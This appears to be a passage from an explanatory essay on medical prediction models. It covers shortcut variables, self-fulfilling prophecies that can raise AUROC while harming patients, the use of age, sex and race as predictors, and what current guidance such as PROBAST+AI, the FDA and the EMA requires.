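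A new hospital can test whether a predictor relies on causes if researchers know what differs there. To test for the scanner shortcut, they should look for a hospital where the portable scanner is no more common among ill patients than among well ones. They should measure how scanner use relates to illness there before running the predictor, then report accuracy separately for each combination of scanner and illness. If accuracy holds in every combination, that is good evidence against reliance on the scanner, but not against reliance on anything else that is the same at both hospitals.

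It also helps to run a second predictor that uses only variables whose relation to the outcome should stay the same. Butler and colleagues describe these stable variables as a baseline for performance in use. They add that unstable variables may still be useful, but nobody can verify this in advance. If the full predictor beats the baseline at the new hospital, its extra variables improved predictions for the patients there, whether or not they are causes. If it does worse, researchers can examine the extra variables one at a time.

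## When may a predictor use a variable that is not a cause?

Suppose a hospital learns that one of its predictors relies on the hour when nurses draw blood. The hour doesn't affect survival, but it reflects how worried the doctors were. People who build and judge predictors disagree about whether the hospital should object.

Some would say that a predictor should use any variable that makes it more accurate where it will be used, since patients gain nothing from a worse forecast. In Nastl and Hardt's 16 tasks, predictors that could use every variable did at least as well in new settings as predictors limited to causes.

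A stricter view is that each variable needs a defensible causal or diagnostic link to the disease. An infection will still cause a fever after the hospital buys new scanners or changes its ward routine, and doctors can check a link they understand. But this rule can exclude useful variables. In Martin and Haufe's diabetes example, breakfast neither causes diabetes nor results from it, yet an accurate predictor needs it to interpret the glucose reading. The rule can also be too lenient, because experts can think of a plausible link between almost any variable and the disease.

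Others make the standard depend on the decision the prediction informs. Similarly, assessors using *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), a tool for appraising medical prediction models, judge a model against its intended use. If a variable is harmless in one use and dangerous in another, no single rule about causes can be right for both.

### Diagnosis and bed planning

Doctors diagnose a disease from its effects, so a rule that allowed only causes would let them diagnose pneumonia from a patient's age and smoking but not from a cough.

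For diagnosis, the accuracy view and the stricter view often lead to the same verdict once testers choose the right patients. For example, a predictor that recognises only chest drains would fail under both views once testers measured its accuracy on patients without a drain.

The two views still disagree about a clue such as the portable scanner, which improves predictions at the first hospital. One objection to using it is that doctors may count it twice. In the worked example from the first section, a patient whose image came from the portable scanner but lacks the real sign of disease has a 77% chance of being ill. A doctor who thinks that figure reflects only the lungs may raise it further, knowing that patients on the portable scanner tend to be ill. Counting the scanner a second time raises the estimate to 98%.

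A manager deciding how many intensive-care beds to staff tomorrow has less reason to worry about variables that are not causes, as long as the correlation lasts. Suppose 40 of 200 inpatients had blood drawn at 4 am, and 25% of those 40 will need an intensive-care bed, compared with 5% of the other 160. The forecast is 10 + 8 = 18 beds. If the hospital starts to draw everyone's blood at 4 am, the same rule applies the 25% rate to all 200 patients and forecasts 50 beds, although the patients are no sicker. Staffing 32 unneeded beds would be expensive, but the manager could easily spot the mistake the next day.

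A forecast that is too low is harder to spot. If the hospital staffs only the 18 beds it was forecast to need, at most 18 patients can occupy them, so the forecast looks correct even if more patients needed a bed. A score bought for planning may also end up helping a doctor decide who gets the last bed. It then informs treatment and should be held to a different standard.

### Predictions that decide who gets treated

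A predicted risk describes what happened to similar patients under the care they received. If doctors change that care because of the prediction, they can make the prediction come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can harm patients in this way and still look accurate.

They imagine a medical centre that wants to avoid overtreating patients with end-stage cancer. It gives radiotherapy only to patients who are likely to survive for six months, and it predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, but their tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre stops treating the patients who benefit most.

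To see what happens to the AUROC, suppose the centre has 500 patients with slow-growing tumours and 500 with fast-growing ones, and has always given everyone radiotherapy. Six-month survival is 60% in the slow group and 40% in the fast group. Without radiotherapy, it would still be 60% in the slow group but only 20% in the fast group. The model correctly predicts survival of 60% and 40% under the current policy, and the centre stops treating patients whose predicted survival is below 50%.

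The opposite can happen with a preventive drug. Suppose 500 people have a 30% risk of a heart attack, 500 have a 10% risk, and nobody is taking the drug. Doctors then give it to the high-risk group, halving that group's risk to 15%.

| Change in treatment | Before | After | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing tumours lose radiotherapy | 500 survive | 400 survive | 60% | 71% |
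| High-risk group gets a preventive drug | 200 heart attacks | 125 heart attacks | 66% | 56% |

The AUROC rises under the harmful policy because that policy widens the gap between the two groups, and it falls under the beneficial policy, which narrows the gap. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would keep the model behind the harmful policy and might withdraw the model behind the beneficial one.

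Using a model in a way that harms patients does not always raise its AUROC. If a hospital withheld intensive care from pneumonia patients with asthma because a model predicted they were at low risk, that prediction would prove wrong. Doctors can make a prediction of a poor outcome come true by withholding treatment in response, but withholding treatment because of a predicted good outcome tends to make the prediction wrong.

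Calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed risks, is more informative in the radiotherapy example. The model still predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has either left treatment unchanged or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. A model that improves care should therefore lose some calibration.

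When a model loses calibration, hospitals often retrain it on newer records. Here, the retrained model would predict 20% survival for fast-growing tumours and would be well calibrated again. But the new records would include no treated patients with such tumours, so no one could learn from them that radiotherapy could help.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a similar problem with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. In its hypothetical example, a hospital denies ECMO to patients with predicted survival below 10%, including people who have had a stem-cell transplant. Their survival may then worsen because they no longer receive it. If the technology improves enough to help them, the hospital will not find out.

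Real forecasts can influence treatment in the same way. If doctors withdraw life support after a poor forecast, the patient's death counts as a correct prediction. *Predicting neurological outcome in adult patients with cardiac arrest* (2022), a review of prediction models, lists self-fulfilling prophecy as a general limitation of research on prognostic factors. Van Amsterdam and colleagues write that prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer, such as the Manchester score, are meant to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. Whether getting less treatment harms these patients depends on whether treatment really is futile for them.

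The proofs cover a simple case in which the model uses one yes-or-no variable, doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. In simulations of this case, some models were harmful even when treatment effects were not extreme, and the AUROC sometimes rose by more than 10 percentage points.

Limiting the model to causes would not have prevented the harm, because a tumour's growth rate really does affect how long the patient lives. The centre needed to predict something else, namely

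benefit = survival with radiotherapy − survival without it.

The benefit of treatment is 20 percentage points for fast-growing tumours and zero for slow-growing ones. A model can predict this benefit from variables that are not causes of survival, provided they help to identify who benefits. But the estimated effect of the treatment must be causal, which requires either trial data or records without hidden confounders.

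Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster randomised trial the best test of whether a model is safe to use. Researchers randomly choose which caregivers have access to the model, then compare patient outcomes between caregivers with and without it. Trial results can be disappointing even when a model's accuracy figures are good. Reinke, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development*, cite software for finding bowel polyps that had improved detection measures. In a randomised trial in community practice, it did not help doctors find more of the clinically relevant polyps, but it did lead to more irrelevant findings and longer procedures.

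### Advice on what to change

A model must use only causes if its predictions are used to tell patients what to change. Raising HDL cholesterol lowers a patient's predicted risk in many models, but drug trials suggest that it does little to protect the heart.

Even when a variable is a true cause, its weight in the predictor may differ from its effect. In the breathlessness example, one more unit of smoking causes one more unit of lung damage. But the more accurate predictor gives smoking a weight of only 0.5, because the breathlessness score contains some of the same information. Reading that weight as the effect of smoking would underestimate the effect by half. Some causes, such as age, are also useless as targets for advice because patients cannot change them.

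### Age, sex and race

Age, sex and race are difficult to classify because each can be a cause, a proxy for something else or a shortcut, and sometimes more than one of these in the same task. In a predictor of pleural effusion, age is a cause because ageing makes heart failure more likely, and heart failure can cause fluid to collect around the lungs. Age is also a proxy for past illnesses missing from the record. If the researchers happened to collect their healthy images from younger people, part of the correlation between age and effusion is a shortcut as well. The predictor's weight on age combines all of these.

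Removing the variable may not remove the information, since neural networks can predict a patient's sex from a chest X-ray. Removing it can also make predictions worse. Suppose a disease affects 30% of men and 10% of women, and doctors order a further test when the predicted risk is at least 25%. With equal numbers of men and women, a model that uses no information about the patients gives everyone a risk of 20%, so nobody gets the test. If the model used sex, it would predict a 30% risk for men, and they would all be tested.

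Keeping the variable can do harm when it reflects unequal care. Suppose two racial groups are equally ill, and a treatment lowers mortality from 30% to 10%. Doctors have treated 80% of one group but only 40% of the other, so mortality has been 14% in the first group and 22% in the second. An accurate model that uses race will predict these rates. If a hospital then reserves scarce treatment for patients with the best outlook, the undertreated group gets even less. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also describe this danger. If the hospital instead gives priority to patients at the highest risk, that group gets more treatment under the same model.

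Leaving out race would not reliably prevent the harm, because postcode or the number of past visits could reveal much the same information. It would be better to predict the risk of death if treated, which is 10% in both groups. Researchers could estimate this risk from the records if doctors' past treatment decisions within each group were unrelated to how ill the patients were.

Brown and colleagues' shortcut testing can detect whether a network's encoding of age is associated with unequal errors, but it cannot show why two groups have different risks. The reason matters for judging fairness. Moons and colleagues define algorithmic bias as benefiting or disadvantaging certain groups "without a justified reason". Different predictions might be justified if the risks differ because of biology, but might not be if they differ because one group has a history of poor care. Measuring accuracy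 in each group does not show which of these caused the difference.

### What current guidance requires

PROBAST+AI contains 34 questions about the patients, input variables, outcome and analysis, for assessing how researchers developed and evaluated a model. None is about whether the inputs cause the outcome or whether the model relies on a shortcut.

Some of the questions would still detect problems described earlier. One is whether the inputs were available when the model was meant to be used, which would rule out diagnosis codes that hospitals complete after discharge. Another is whether people determined the outcome without knowing the inputs. But the scanner type is available at the right time and easy to record consistently, so a model that relied on it could pass both.

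The radiotherapy model could also get good answers to all 34 questions. An assessor might still object under the tool's separate heading of applicability, because survival under the old treatment policy is the wrong outcome for deciding whom to treat, but would have to notice this without a specific prompt. Reporting standards for prediction studies help a little, since authors who follow them describe the treatments patients received and how the analysis handled them. The standards do not prescribe how to build or test a model.

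Reinke and colleagues' guidance on surgical AI comes closer to a causal check. They worked with 92 experts to compile 18 common pitfalls and 124 best practices in validating software that analyses surgical video. One pitfall is spurious correlation, for instance when a model infers which instrument is present from the colour of the surgeon's gloves.

To keep models from relying on spurious variables, Reinke and colleagues recommend that clinicians flag variables that are implausible causes of the outcome but may accompany it because of workflow, equipment or local habits. Developers should then change the suspected variables, in real or artificial data, to see whether the predictions change, and report results separately for relevant subgroups. These steps can show that a model relies on a variable someone already suspects, but they don't establish what causes the outcome. The recommendations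 are voluntary, and Reinke and colleagues describe the collection as an aid to choosing suitable practices, not a "compliance framework".

Researchers in the field still have much to improve, even on simpler matters. Reinke and colleagues reviewed 46 papers on surgical AI from a leading 2023 conference and found that 89% did not address fairness or bias. A less detailed review of 89 papers from the 2025 conference found no general improvement in validation.

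Van Amsterdam and colleagues also discuss guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA). The FDA's principles for machine learning in medical devices include monitoring for safety once a product is in use, but this seems to focus mostly on predictive performance. The EMA's paper on AI in the life cycle of medicines recommends planned monitoring of predictive performance only. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention no requirement from either agency to check whether a model relies on causes. They consider performance monitoring insufficient because a model like the one for radiotherapy can score better after it starts to harm patients.
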